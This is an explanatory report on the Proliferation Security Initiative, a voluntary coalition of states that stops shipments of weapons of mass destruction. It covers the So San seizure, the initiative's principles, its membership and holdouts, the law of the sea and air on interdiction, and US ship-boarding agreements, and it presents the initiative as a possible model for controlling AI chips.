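# The Proliferation Security Initiative: a voluntary coalition for intercepting weapons shipments, and its use as a model for AI chips

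## How the initiative began and what its members promise

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a voluntary coalition of states that cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction (WMD, meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons), the missiles that deliver them, and goods used to make either. President George W. Bush announced it on 31 May 2003, and more than 100 states have since endorsed its founding text, the Statement of Interdiction Principles. Interdiction means stopping a shipment in transit by refusing it passage or by diverting, searching or seizing it. The initiative is not based on a treaty, and members face no penalty for doing nothing. It could also serve as a model for controlling AI chips, the high-end processors that train and run advanced AI models, because states that wanted to keep these chips from a forbidden project would also have to stop goods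 in transit.

### The So San

The initiative grew out of a failed seizure. By mid-November 2002 the United States was tracking a freighter called the So San, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported, and when American officials asked Yemen about the cargo, Yemen denied having bought any missiles. Washington tipped off Spain, and on 9 December the Spanish frigate Navarra intercepted the ship in the Arabian Sea. Spain's defence minister described the boarding in Voice of America's *Spain Gives Details of Sosan Capture* (2002): the captain refused to halt, the Spanish fired warning shots, and special forces went aboard by helicopter and launch. Under sacks of cement they found 15 Scuds, which are short-range ballistic missiles. Ahlström (2005), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a legal study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adds that the missiles had conventional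 warheads and that the ship also held 23 containers of nitric acid, an oxidizer for rocket engines. (The minister's figure was more than 80 drums of chemicals.)

Accounts differ on the So San's flag state, the state where it was registered. This matters because a ship on the high seas is under its flag state's jurisdiction. Ahlström says the So San was registered in Cambodia and notes that sources disagree about whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) calls it North Korean-flagged and explains that the boarding was legal because North Korea's registry held no ship of that name. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, Dunne (2013), a former head of counter-proliferation policy at the British customs authority, describes a North Korean-owned ship under a Cambodian flag of convenience, meaning one from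 an open registry that accepts foreign owners with few conditions. He says the Spanish boarded the ship on the ground that it was stateless, since it flew no flag.

These accounts are partly compatible, since a ship could have North Korean owners, be registered in Cambodia and fly no flag when boarded. But each account implies a slightly different legal basis for the boarding. Dunne points out that his own version has a weakness, because it is hard to see why the navy needed to search the hold if it boarded only to find out the ship's nationality.

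Yemen then protested that the missiles were its own, part of an old order from North Korea, and demanded them back. On 11 December the United States let the ship go. That day the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said that international law did not prohibit Yemen from accepting the missiles (White House, 2002). He said the navy could stop and search the ship, but there was "no clear authority to seize the shipment". Yemen received the Scuds after reportedly promising not to pass them on or to buy more from North Korea.

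Fleischer said that the authority for a seizure was not clear, which is a narrower claim than the usual retelling, in which the law simply forbade one. Spanish officials apparently thought they had a reason to hold the ship, because its manifest listed neither the missiles nor the acid. Al-Bab's *The 'So San' affair* cites experts quoted in the Washington Post who thought that the ship was breaking various laws, and that if Iran had been the buyer, officials would very probably have found some technical ground for keeping the missiles. Other experts told the Los Angeles Times that, once Yemen had claimed the order, the administration had made the only decision it could. Most likely, the legal gap was real but political considerations determined how much it mattered. North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded an apology and compensation.

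### From Krakow to Paris

The timing of the release was awkward for Washington because one day earlier, on 10 December, the White House had published a national strategy against WMD in which it called effective interdiction a critical part of US policy. Ahlström sees the episode as an important push towards something new. The Congressional Research Service agrees, but says the initiative was only "partially" a response to the legal gaps.

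Bush announced the response in Krakow, Poland, almost six months later. He said that when such weapons or their components were in transit, "we must have the means and authority to seize them", and that the United States and its allies had begun working on "new agreements" to search planes and ships. Ahlström notes that Bush did not define "suspect cargo" or "illegal weapons", or say whether the partners meant to seize such things anywhere in the world or only on their own territory.

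Ten states joined the United States to work out the details: Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. They met three times that summer.

- In Madrid, on 12 June, they agreed on little more than homework. Each government would look at what its existing laws allowed, and they would encourage the export control regimes (groups of supplier states that agree on which sensitive goods to license) to take the initiative into account.
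- In Brisbane, on 10 July, they turned to the actions needed to stop shipments at sea, in the air and on land, and agreed to share more intelligence and to hold joint exercises. They also repeated that anything they did would stay within existing domestic and international law.
- In Paris, on 3 and 4 September, they adopted the Statement of Interdiction Principles.

The Statement came only three months after Bush's speech in Krakow, but it was less ambitious. The aim in Krakow had been to acquire authority to seize shipments, but by the Paris meeting the governments were asking what they could do with the authority they already had. Ahlström attributes this shift to early questions about whether interdictions would be legal. He guesses that the group avoided a treaty because binding agreements take long to negotiate and some member states would have needed parliamentary approval. The Congressional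 Research Service adds that other countries were hesitant at first because they were concerned about their sovereignty and free passage at sea, and that US policymakers wanted an informal arrangement anyway.

### The four principles

The Proliferation Security Initiative (2018) publishes the full Statement on its website. The Statement has a two-paragraph preamble and four principles. Under the first principle, members promise to take "effective measures", alone or with others, to interdict transfers of WMD, delivery systems and related materials to and from states and groups "of proliferation concern". Under the second, they promise to adopt quick procedures for exchanging information, protect one another's classified material, and commit "appropriate resources" to interdiction, but the Statement includes no measure of how much is appropriate.

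The third principle addresses the problem that the So San incident exposed. Members commit to "review and work to strengthen" their national laws where necessary, and to work to strengthen international law in appropriate ways. Ahlström finds no duty to produce a result in this wording, so a government that reviews its customs code, finds a gap and fails to get an amendment through parliament has still kept its commitment.

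The fourth principle contains the practical promises, which depend on several trade terms. Cargo is in transit when it passes through a state's territory without being unloaded. It is trans-shipped when it is unloaded in one state and reloaded for another, typically by moving a container from one ship to the next. Dual-use goods have both civilian and weapons uses, and they make up most of what the Statement calls "related materials". Export control regimes list many of these goods by name, and many governments also have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item if its end use is suspect. According to Dunne, the vast majority of the initiative's interdictions concern containers of dual-use goods, rather than missiles like the Scuds hidden under cement, and occur when the containers are about to leave the exporting country or are being trans-shipped.

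Members commit themselves to six actions:

1. They will not transport such cargo to or from a state or group of concern, or help to do so, and will not let anyone under their jurisdiction do it.
2. They will board and search ships that fly their own flag, if they reasonably suspect them of carrying such cargo, and seize what they find. They may act on their own initiative or because another state has asked and shown good cause.
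3. They will "seriously consider" letting other states board and search those ships and seize the cargo.
4. They will take "appropriate actions" to stop or search suspect ships in their own ports and coastal waters, and will set conditions for ships entering or leaving, such as a search before entry.
5. They will make suspect aircraft crossing their airspace land for inspection, or refuse them passage in advance.
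6. If traffickers use their ports or airfields for trans-shipment, they will inspect the suspect ships, aircraft or other transport and seize the cargo.

Members promise to take all the steps on the list only "to the extent their national legal authorities permit" and consistently with their obligations under international law. Even the firm commitments, such as those to "inspect" and "seize", therefore require a government to do only what its own laws allow. For example, a state whose customs officers have no power over goods in transit breaks no promise by letting those goods through.

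Within that limit, the commitments still vary in strength, and they tend to be firmest where a state gives up least. Every flag state can already search its own ships, so Ahlström concludes that promising to do so adds nothing to the law. Inspecting cargo in one's own ports is similar. The main concession is letting a foreign navy board one's ships. This was also the central issue in the So San case, because only the flag state could have given clear permission. Here the drafters asked members only to "seriously consider" consenting, so a member that seriously considers a request and then refuses it has complied.

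An American government brochure, *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003), made the initiative sound a good deal stronger than what the eleven governments had signed up to. In the brochure, dated 15 September 2003, eleven days after the Paris meeting, the matching bullet point begins simply with "Consent". The brochure also says members are to prevent the use of their ports for trans-shipment, whereas under the agreed text they only inspect and seize shipments.

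The Statement also has gaps. It has no clause on stopping another state's ship on the high seas without that state's consent, and Ahlström suspects that the members had realised how weak their legal position would be there. (He thinks the promise about coastal waters could also conflict with the right of foreign ships to pass through them.) "Related materials" has no definition, which makes it hard to turn the ban on transport into a law that a shipping company could follow. "Reasonably suspected" has no agreed meaning either. Dunne reports that in some member states officers will act only on evidence of an offence, which is a much higher standard, and that in some the enforcement authority must pay the costs if a detained cargo turns out to be lawful. This has made officials reluctant to look for suspect cargo. The Congressional Research Service notes that the initiative covers only commercial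 transport. When a Pakistani military aircraft picked up missiles in North Korea in the summer of 2002, no member could have intercepted it under these principles.

Dunne concludes that even if the Statement had existed when the So San was intercepted, the initiative itself would have supplied no grounds for boarding, searching or seizing. The Spanish navy would have had to ask Cambodia for permission, and could then have kept the missiles only if there were reasonable grounds to think that they contravened Cambodian law. An international basis for seizure came later, with the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea of 2006 and 2009, and even those would have helped only if Cambodia had written them into its own law. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious and calls it unclear whether the result would have been different. Dunne's argument is stronger, at least on the law.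 The initiative might still have made Cambodia more likely to agree, because a government that has publicly endorsed the principles finds it harder to refuse. Cambodia was on the list of endorsing states by April 2013, as was Yemen.

### No list of targets

The Statement does not name any countries. Its targets are "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". In practice, these are the countries or groups that "the PSI participants involved" decide are engaged in proliferation, either by trying to develop or acquire WMD and delivery systems or by selling, buying or helping to move them. The members never vote as a whole on a target. The few governments handling a given shipment decide, and a different few may decide differently about another shipment.

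Dunne, who knew the practice from the inside, says that no informal list exists either. A government that wants help sends a request with information about the sender or the buyer, and the government that receives it judges whether the suspicion is reasonable. By his account, interdictions target shipments, and the buyer's identity is part of the evidence about a shipment. Working without a list is useful because procurement networks change their names and routes faster than diplomats could update one, and because a state can join without publicly declaring another state its enemy.

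Ahlström objects that the definition doesn't depend on what the target has agreed to. Some states never joined the treaties that would forbid them a given weapon, and the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all protect trade in dual-use goods for peaceful purposes. A state could therefore become "of concern" without having broken any rule that applies to it. In November 2003 John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, indicated that members would target shipments to non-state actors or to states pursuing WMD in violation of international law, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. The definition in the Statement is broader, because it doesn't require a violation of international law. Ahlström also finds the promise to respect "relevant" international law loose, since outsiders could take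 it to mean that members choose which law is relevant.

### "An activity, not an organization"

At their fourth meeting, in London in October 2003, the members described the initiative as an activity and not an organization, and officials have repeated the phrase since. The description is accurate, since the initiative has no secretariat, treaty or budget of its own. The Operational Experts Group, made up of 21 members, plans meetings and exercises and makes decisions by consensus, without formal rules of procedure. Ahlström notes that the Statement refers to members' "commitments" and never to their "obligations", and concludes that they did not mean to bind themselves legally. According to Dunne, endorsement requires a state to take only the actions it is "able and willing to take".

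Some early critics doubted that such an informal arrangement was serious or would last. Others, including the Bush administration, thought it worked because it was informal. President Barack Obama seemed to side with the critics in April 2009, when he called for turning efforts such as the PSI into "durable international institutions". Members welcomed the call for durability but disagreed about turning the PSI into an institution. Four years later, the only change Dunne could find was that the United States had become a focal point, which passes on information and coordinates the calendar.

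## Which states endorse it and which stay out

### How a state joins

Any state can join the initiative by publicly endorsing the Statement of Interdiction Principles. Nobody checks whether the new member has laws that allow a seizure, or the customs officers and patrol boats to carry one out. There is also no fixed office to notify. Nigeria notified the United States of its endorsement, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Nigeria Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* (2025), while Guinea-Bissau notified Morocco, according to Panafrican News Agency's *Guinea-Bissau endorses Proliferation Security Initiative*.

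Early on, the members said that a participant should also make an "effective contribution", but they never set a standard for one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department published a list of steps it encouraged participants to take. Participants should endorse the Statement publicly "if possible", review their laws and report what those laws allow, identify national assets that could help, and name a contact for interdiction requests. They should also be willing to join exercises and real operations, and to consider further agreements, such as treaties on boarding ships. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service wrote that these requirements "appear to be fairly weak". The 2018 edition of its report calls them "fairly general in nature".

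In its twentieth-anniversary joint statement, the Proliferation Security Initiative (2023) said that states follow the principles within their capacity, so even a country with very little can remain a member. Afghanistan is still on the initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024), although the Taliban have since overthrown the government that endorsed the principles. Libya and Yemen are also on the list, though rival governments have divided both countries for much of the past decade.

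### From 11 states to 116

The Proliferation Security Initiative now has 116 endorsing states, counting the Holy See. Participants in a Tokyo exercise gave this figure in December 2025 in the *APER Joint Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025). The initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* page listed no newer endorsement in May 2026, but this is weak evidence that the number hasn't changed, because the page doesn't mention Nigeria's endorsement either.

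Most of the growth came in the first seven years. A PSI chronology kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, records 75 supporting states by June 2006, and the Congressional Research Service counted 97 plus the Holy See in late 2010. Recruitment then slowed. Saint Lucia became the 100th state in July 2012, and the total had reached only 105 by 2018. The State Department's spokesman put it at 106 in June 2023 (Miller, 2023, *Proliferation Security Initiative's 20th Anniversary and High-Level Political Meeting*).

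Nine governments endorsed in 2024, eight of them African. At the start of that year, the United States and Morocco hosted a meeting in Marrakesh between 13 members and 22 African countries that had not yet joined. Benin, Equatorial Guinea, Ghana, Togo and Zambia endorsed at the meeting. TASS's *Five more African countries join Proliferation Security Initiative* reported that The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi and Nigeria were ready to follow soon, and all but Malawi have done so. Madagascar joined in March. Tonga, the only one of the nine outside Africa, endorsed in October, about two weeks after taking part in an exercise in Sydney. Nigeria, the most recent addition, endorsed in March 2025. Africa now has 15 endorsing states, up from six at the end of 2023.

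The other published totals were correct when written. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Control Regimes, HCOC and PSI Membership* (2024) both give 112, which was the total after Madagascar joined. The U.S. Department of State's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* (2024) gives 115. The official list is dated 19 November 2024 but includes Nigeria, which endorsed four months later, so its editors evidently added Nigeria without changing the date.

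Russia is also no longer on the official list, a departure the totals don't show. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 list has 105 names, including Russia. Micronesia and Palau have joined since, which should have brought the total to 107 by June 2023, but Miller gave 106. That total adds up only if Russia was no longer counted by then.

### Russia, South Korea and Malaysia

Russia announced that it would join on 31 May 2004, at the first anniversary meeting in Krakow, and it later sat in the Operational Experts Group. In October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to an experts' meeting in Rome. Russia's protest is the best clue to what it wanted in the group. TASS's *Moscow protests Italy's move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting* quotes the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, who said Russia had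 for years defended the principles that the initiative should target no particular country and that seizures must respect international law and members' own laws.

This suggests that Russia joined at least partly to restrain the others. Zakharova was speaking during a dispute and had good reason to make Russia's role sound principled, but her account is plausible because the experts' group decides by consensus, so a member could hold up plans it disliked. TASS later reported that Russia "suspended its participation" in 2022. The Statement has no procedure for suspending or expelling anyone, so it is hard to say whether Russia left or the others removed it.

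South Korea, a close American ally, waited six years to endorse the Statement. In September 2007 it sent observers to an exercise in New Zealand, but a month later it stayed out of one hosted by Japan, reportedly because it didn't want to antagonise North Korea. The North had warned that it would treat South Korean membership as an "act of war". North Korea's nuclear test on 25 May 2009 left the South with much less reason to hold back, and it endorsed the Statement the next day.

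Malaysia joined on 29 April 2014 as the 103rd state, probably more because of its relationship with the United States than out of concern about weapons. Santoro and Lockman had argued in the Bangkok Post (2013) that Southeast Asian governments endorsed the initiative mainly as a concession to the United States. These governments worried less about proliferation than the US government did, had more pressing priorities, and thought controls were costly. A presidential visit or an offer of training could outweigh these concerns. Thailand announced its decision during President Obama's visit in November 2012, and Brunei and the Philippines saw the initiative as a way to improve their maritime security. Malaysia's endorsement fits the pattern, as it came within days of a visit by Obama to Kuala Lumpur. Vietnam joined in May (TASS, *Vietnam joins Proliferation Security Initiative*).

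Santoro and Lockman concluded from this that a government that signs up to please Washington can take part only in the operations it likes, or leave the work to others, and that few people would notice because interdictions are often secret.

### The holdouts and their reasons

China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Africa, Egypt, Brazil and Mexico have not endorsed the Statement. Some have explained why much more fully than others.

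China announced in September 2005 that it would not take part because of concerns about the initiative's legality. It had already opposed the idea in the UN Security Council, which adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 to require all states to control WMD-related goods. American drafts of the resolution called on states to interdict shipments if necessary. China objected, and the Council replaced "interdict" with a phrase about "cooperative action". China also stayed away from the 2007 exercise in Japan, reportedly for the same reason as South Korea.

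In March 2006, Indonesia turned down a direct request to join from the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice. It said the initiative violated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that sets out the rights of ships and coastal states. The treaty is particularly important to Indonesia because it gives the country sovereignty over the waters between its islands. In June, Indonesia's defence minister said the government was considering partial cooperation, case by case, but it never endorsed the initiative.

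India and Pakistan have not endorsed the initiative, but both sent observers to Deep Sabre II, an exercise that Singapore hosted in 2009 with about 2,000 personnel and 18 ships. A 2011 Indian newspaper headline, which the Congressional Research Service cites, sums up India's position as "War Games Fine but No More". Both countries have an obvious reason for caution because they built nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state can count as "of proliferation concern" without having broken any treaty, so either government might be endorsing a rule that others could use against its own imports.

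South Africa and Egypt belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries outside the great-power alliances. Santoro and Lockman report that prominent members of the movement disliked "coalitions of the willing" and thought that the Bush administration preferred military tools to formal arms control. The timing made this worse, because Bush announced the initiative within months of invading Iraq without a clear UN mandate, in search of weapons that turned out not to exist. South Africa and Egypt may well share these objections, but membership of the movement alone doesn't explain why they stay out, since Singapore and Malaysia are also members and have endorsed the initiative.

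A state can also help without endorsing. The Congressional Research Service notes that outsiders sometimes join interdictions or exchange information, and that Taiwan has taken part in WMD-related interdictions. Observing an exercise can be a first step towards endorsing, as it was for South Korea and Malaysia, but India has observed since at least 2007 without endorsing. Participants in the 2025 Tokyo exercise said it was important to work with both "endorsers and non-endorsers". Outsiders can therefore cooperate when it suits them and avoid the political drawbacks of endorsing, which gives them less practical reason to endorse.

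### Security, autonomy and influence

In *Why is the proliferation security initiative a problematic solution?*, Onderco and van Hooft (2016) use alliance theory to explain why several countries with strong non-proliferation records and good reasons to want traffickers stopped have still hesitated to join an arrangement that requires almost nothing of them. They argue that a government deciding whether to join seeks the best mix of security from the threat, autonomy to make its own decisions, and influence over what the group does.

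Onderco and van Hooft argue that an informal arrangement such as the PSI disadvantages weaker states in one way. It takes little autonomy from them, but it also leaves the strongest member free. A formal international organisation constrains powerful states more. It also reduces uncertainty for weaker states, because it fixes the existing ranking of states. In the PSI, the United States has the most intelligence and the largest navy, so it will often be one of the few governments that decide whom to suspect. An endorsing state is publicly associated with these decisions but has no vote on them.

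They then compare states that take different views of American dominance. They find that security interests mostly lead the United States, its supporters and "nuclear capable" states to endorse the initiative. The main motive among states that reject it is opposition to American dominance. They expect this opposition to reinforce itself, because states that already distrust American power see the informal arrangement as illegitimate, which weakens it over time and confirms their distrust. They conclude that governments should reconsider the trend towards informal security arrangements.

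China fits this account well. It objected to the initiative's legality, and it got the word "interdict" removed from a resolution in the Security Council, where it has a veto. China has both autonomy and influence in the Council, and it would have had much less of each in the PSI. Indonesia also fits, since cooperating case by case would have let it keep its autonomy while gaining some of the security.

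India is harder to explain. On this theory it looks like a supporter, because it has nuclear weapons, has drawn steadily closer to the United States since the mid-2000s, and has watched the exercises for years. Worry that the rules could be used against it explains India's absence at least as well as opposition to American dominance does. China and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons and stay out, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about nuclear-capable states, at least if that category includes them. South Korea's delay doesn't fit the finding neatly either, because it stayed out for fear that joining would increase the threat to its security.

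These cases fit the three-part framework better than they fit the finding. Governments do seem to trade off security, autonomy and influence, but security can count against joining, and Malaysia and Thailand seem to have joined for the sake of their relations with Washington. Their example also suggests that states give up little autonomy in practice when they endorse the initiative. If so, the states that still refuse mostly do so to avoid being seen to approve of it.

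### What the members reply

Members answer the complaint about sovereignty and free passage by pointing to the Statement's legal limits. American officials say that the initiative helps states enforce existing export controls and doesn't rewrite the law. Santoro and Lockman add that every operation up to 2013 complied with international law, and that this quietened the critics.

The reply answers the legal objection well, but some governments were also worried about pressure. According to World Politics Review's *Maritime Security Cooperation*, the initiative has led to a general expectation that flag states will consent to searches for WMD, although they have no legal duty to. Supporters count this as a success, but a government that guards its sovereignty might see it as the pressure it feared, since it now has to justify refusals that used to be routine. In *The Proliferation Security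 Initiative: Coming in from the Cold*, Huisken (2006) thought the PSI was maturing into a useful and accepted measure, but that many states would see a risk to their reputations in acting where the law was so unclear.

The United States has weakened its position in this argument by never ratifying the Law of the Sea Convention. In 2008 the vice chief of naval operations, Admiral Patrick Walsh, told a Senate committee that staying out of the treaty "inhibits us in our efforts to expand" the PSI. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told senators in 2012 that joining would probably attract new partners. The treaty's opponents in Washington replied that it would limit American sovereignty, an objection similar to the one Indonesia and others raise against the PSI.

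The critics are right that the PSI began under American leadership. CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative* describes the early initiative as "very much a creature of the United States". Members have since tried to share leadership more widely. Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States take turns hosting Asia-Pacific exercises, South Korea hosted the twentieth anniversary meeting, and Morocco co-hosted the meeting in Marrakesh. Santoro and Lockman had recommended roughly this approach, though they warned that America's allies could be seen as its "deputy sheriffs". Sharing leadership may have made it easier for smaller states to join, but the large holdouts still haven't.

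### The gaps around North Korea and Iran

The initiative's membership is strongest among flag states. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the three largest registers by tonnage, and all three have endorsed it. A 2012 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that ships under flags of convenience made over 70 per cent of the reported sea transfers of destabilising military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics. The flags of Panama, Liberia, Belize, Malta and Honduras appeared most often, and all five states are members. Equatorial Guinea and Tonga, which joined in 2024, also have open registries. Other states with open registries, including Comoros, Lebanon, Mauritius and Myanmar, remain outside, and a shipowner can change registries easily.

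Endorsement is patchier along the main sea lanes. Malaysia and Singapore have endorsed the initiative, and both lie along the Strait of Malacca, the usual route between East Asia and the Indian Ocean. But Indonesia has not endorsed it, and it lies on the other side of the strait and controls the main alternatives, the Sunda and Lombok straits. Egypt, which runs the Suez Canal, has not endorsed it either. Tight regulation of the canal can give officials a chance to delay a ship and find a reason to board it, but using that chance depends on the Egyptian government.

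All of Iran's seven land neighbours except Pakistan have endorsed the initiative (Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Iraq, Turkey and Turkmenistan). Every Arab state on the Gulf has also endorsed it, as has Oman, which faces Iran across the Strait of Hormuz. The main gap around Iran is to the north, where ships can cross the Caspian Sea directly between Iran and Russia.

North Korea, by contrast, borders China, Russia and South Korea, and only South Korea is a member. Goods can travel from China into North Korea by train, truck or aircraft without entering any member's territory or airspace, or by coastal ship without entering a member's waters. Because China borders Pakistan and Pakistan borders Iran, cargo could also travel from North Korea to Iran by land or air without passing through a state that has promised to stop it.

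## The legal power to stop, search and seize

The initiative creates no new legal powers. Dunne finds that endorsing the Statement does not allow a state to do anything it could not lawfully do before. The National Academies likewise concluded that the PSI and similar informal arrangements have not created new international legal authority. Members who want to intercept a shipment therefore need another legal basis, usually a customs law, the flag state's consent, a treaty or a UN Security Council resolution.

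Governments may need to rely on more than one legal power, because stopping a ship, searching it and keeping its cargo are separate acts in law. A government can have the power to search a ship but not to keep what it finds. Its powers depend largely on where the shipment is. The main rules at sea are in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and those for the air are in the 1944 Chicago Convention. Even the United States, which has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, accepts its rules on navigation as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

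### Ports and coastal waters

States have the most power in their own ports. A harbour is part of a state's internal waters, where the state has the same sovereignty as on land and foreign merchant ships have no general right to enter. Under Article 25 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a state can also enforce its conditions for entering port, such as a prior search, on ships that are on their way in. Once a ship has docked, customs officers can board it, open the containers and seize the goods, if the goods are illegal under national law. Dunne says most of the initiative's interdictions take place in port. Even when a navy intercepts a ship at sea, the detention and seizure happen in port, under local customs law.

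Outside the harbour, a state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The state is sovereign there too (Article 2), but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage (Article 17). They can sail through, or to and from a port, as long as their passage is "not prejudicial to the peace, good order or security" of the coastal state. Article 19 lists 12 kinds of activity that count as prejudicial, including weapons practice, spying and fishing, but it does not list carrying WMD.

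According to Dunne, most states therefore think that a coastal state can't board a ship in innocent passage just because it is carrying weapons materials. Others think that the coastal state can pass laws allowing it to, a position for which he cites a RAND training manual of 2009. The majority seems to have the better argument. Nearly everything on the list in Article 19 is something a ship does, and not something it carries. Article 23 sets out precautions for ships that carry nuclear or other dangerous substances in innocent passage, which would make little sense if the cargo alone ended the right. And Article 27 lets a coastal state make arrests on a passing ship to suppress drug trafficking, but has no matching exception for weapons. (It does have one for crimes whose consequences reach the coastal state, but a shipment bound for another country would rarely fit.)

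The coastal state has more power over a ship that has just left one of its ports. Article 27 allows it to investigate and make arrests aboard while the ship crosses the territorial sea. Between 12 and 24 miles out, the state can also act against breaches of its customs laws (Article 33), but only those that concern its own territory or territorial sea. This power covers a ship smuggling goods into or out of the state, but not one that is passing by.

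Coastal states have even less power in straits used for international navigation. Ships and aircraft have a right of transit passage there, which the states on either side must not hamper or suspend (Articles 38 and 44). Those states can make rules on traffic safety, pollution, fishing, and loading or unloading goods in breach of their customs laws (Article 42), but not on what cargo a ship may carry through. A similar right covers the normal shipping routes through Indonesia's archipelago (Article 53).

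Indonesia's absence from the initiative therefore matters less than one might expect from its location. Even if it endorsed the Statement, it could not stop a foreign ship in the Sunda or Lombok strait merely for carrying missile parts. Its help would be more useful with ships that call at its ports or fly its flag.

### The high seas

Beyond the territorial sea, a ship is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state. Article 92 sets this rule for the high seas, and Article 58 extends it to the zone up to 200 miles from shore where coastal states have rights over fishing and the seabed.

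Unless a treaty gives it further powers, a navy may board a foreign merchant ship without permission only if it has reasonable grounds under Article 110. It must suspect the ship of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting (a rule aimed at pirate radio stations), or suspect that the ship has no nationality or is hiding that it shares the navy's own. Suspected WMD trafficking is not one of the grounds. Under this right of visit, officers first check the ship's papers and can examine the ship further only if they are still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is due compensation.

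The right to board a ship does not by itself include the right to seize the ship or its cargo. Any state may seize a pirate ship, and its courts may decide the penalties (Article 105), but no article gives states this power over a ship carrying nuclear or missile parts. Even when the ship is stateless, as the Spanish said the So San was, lawyers disagree about whether the boarding state can apply its own law to the cargo or needs some further connection to the case.

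States generally can't stop or search another government's ships. On the high seas, warships have complete immunity from every state but their own (Article 95), as do ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service (Article 96). They keep their immunity in foreign territorial waters, where the coastal state can do little more than require a warship that ignores its laws to leave. The immunity depends on how the government uses the ship, so a state-owned freighter on an ordinary commercial voyage doesn't qualify.

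### National airspace

A state has more power over a civil aircraft above its territory than over a ship off its coast, because aircraft have no general right of innocent passage. Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, including the airspace above its territorial sea. Scheduled flights need permission to cross it (Article 6), though many states have granted one another's airlines a general right to do so. Other civil flights can cross without prior permission, but the state can require them to land (Article 5). Once an aircraft is on the ground, officials can search it (Article 16). Article 35 forbids aircraft to carry "munitions of war" over a state without its permission, and lets each state decide what counts as munitions.

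Dunne describes three ways to use these powers. A state can refuse an aircraft permission to fly over, grant permission on condition that it lands for inspection, or force it to land. Forcing an aircraft to land is by far the hardest. In 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, states added Article 3 bis to the convention, under which they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people aboard. A state may therefore have few lawful ways to enforce an order to land if the pilot ignores it. Dunne finds no legal basis for interdicting aircraft outside national airspace.

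The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. Military, customs and police aircraft need another state's permission to enter its airspace, but that state generally can't search them once it has let them land. A government that wants to protect a shipment from a search can therefore use a military transport, as Pakistan did when it collected missiles from North Korea in 2002.

### Arranging consent in advance

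Most interdictions on the high seas need the flag state's consent, and the United States has tried to arrange that consent in advance. Between 2004 and 2010 it signed 11 ship-boarding agreements, which are bilateral treaties on how each side asks the other for permission to board its ships. The partners were Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands (2004), Croatia, Cyprus and Belize (2005), Malta and Mongolia (2007), the Bahamas (2008), and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (2010). The agreements were modeled on similar arrangements against drug smuggling, according to the U.S. State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements*.

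All the partners except Croatia have open registries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.; Allies Seek Right to Board Ships in WMD Search* reported that Panama and Liberia had some 6,000 ocean-going ships, and that a senior Pentagon official had called agreements with such states a priority. A few agreements could therefore cover a large share of world shipping. The U.S. State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) said that by August 2004 more than half of the commercial fleet was open to these boarding procedures. *Limits on the Use of Force in Maritime Operations* says that Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands alone account for more than half of the world's tonnage, but the State Department reached its figure only by including agreements from other PSI partners.

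The Congressional Research Service cites the 2012 study, which linked flags of convenience to over 70 per cent of reported sea transfers of arms, dual-use goods and narcotics, to support the focus on open registries. But the Service also reports that more than 70 per cent of all commercial ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's. Open-registry ships may therefore be no more likely than others to carry such cargo, and they matter mainly because there are so many of them. Of the five flags that appeared most often in the study, only Honduras has no boarding agreement with the United States.

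The procedure is much the same in each agreement. If American officers suspect a ship in international waters whose crew says it is registered in the Marshall Islands, they send the islands' maritime authority the ship's name, position and route, along with the reason for their suspicion, and ask it to confirm the ship's nationality and allow a search. The authority can agree, send its own officers, propose a joint search or refuse. For Liberia, a company called LISCR gives consent as the government's agent, according to the trade publication Marine Link. The agreements are reciprocal, so the Marshall Islands police could in principle ask to board an American ship.

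The Congressional Research Service says that the flag state typically has two hours to refuse. But the agreements vary, both in the time they allow and in what happens if no answer comes:

- Liberia and Panama have two hours, after which silence counts as consent, the Arms Control Association reported.
- The Marshall Islands have four hours under the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands*. If they don't answer, the Americans may board, check documents, question people and search the ship.
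- Belize has two hours, but under the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* it can ask for more time or information. If it doesn't answer, the Americans must first contact it to find out why. If they can't reach it, they may board to check the ship's nationality, and may search only once they are satisfied that the ship is from Belize.
- Croatia has four hours, but its silence doesn't count as consent. Under the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Croatia*, the Americans need its express written authorisation.
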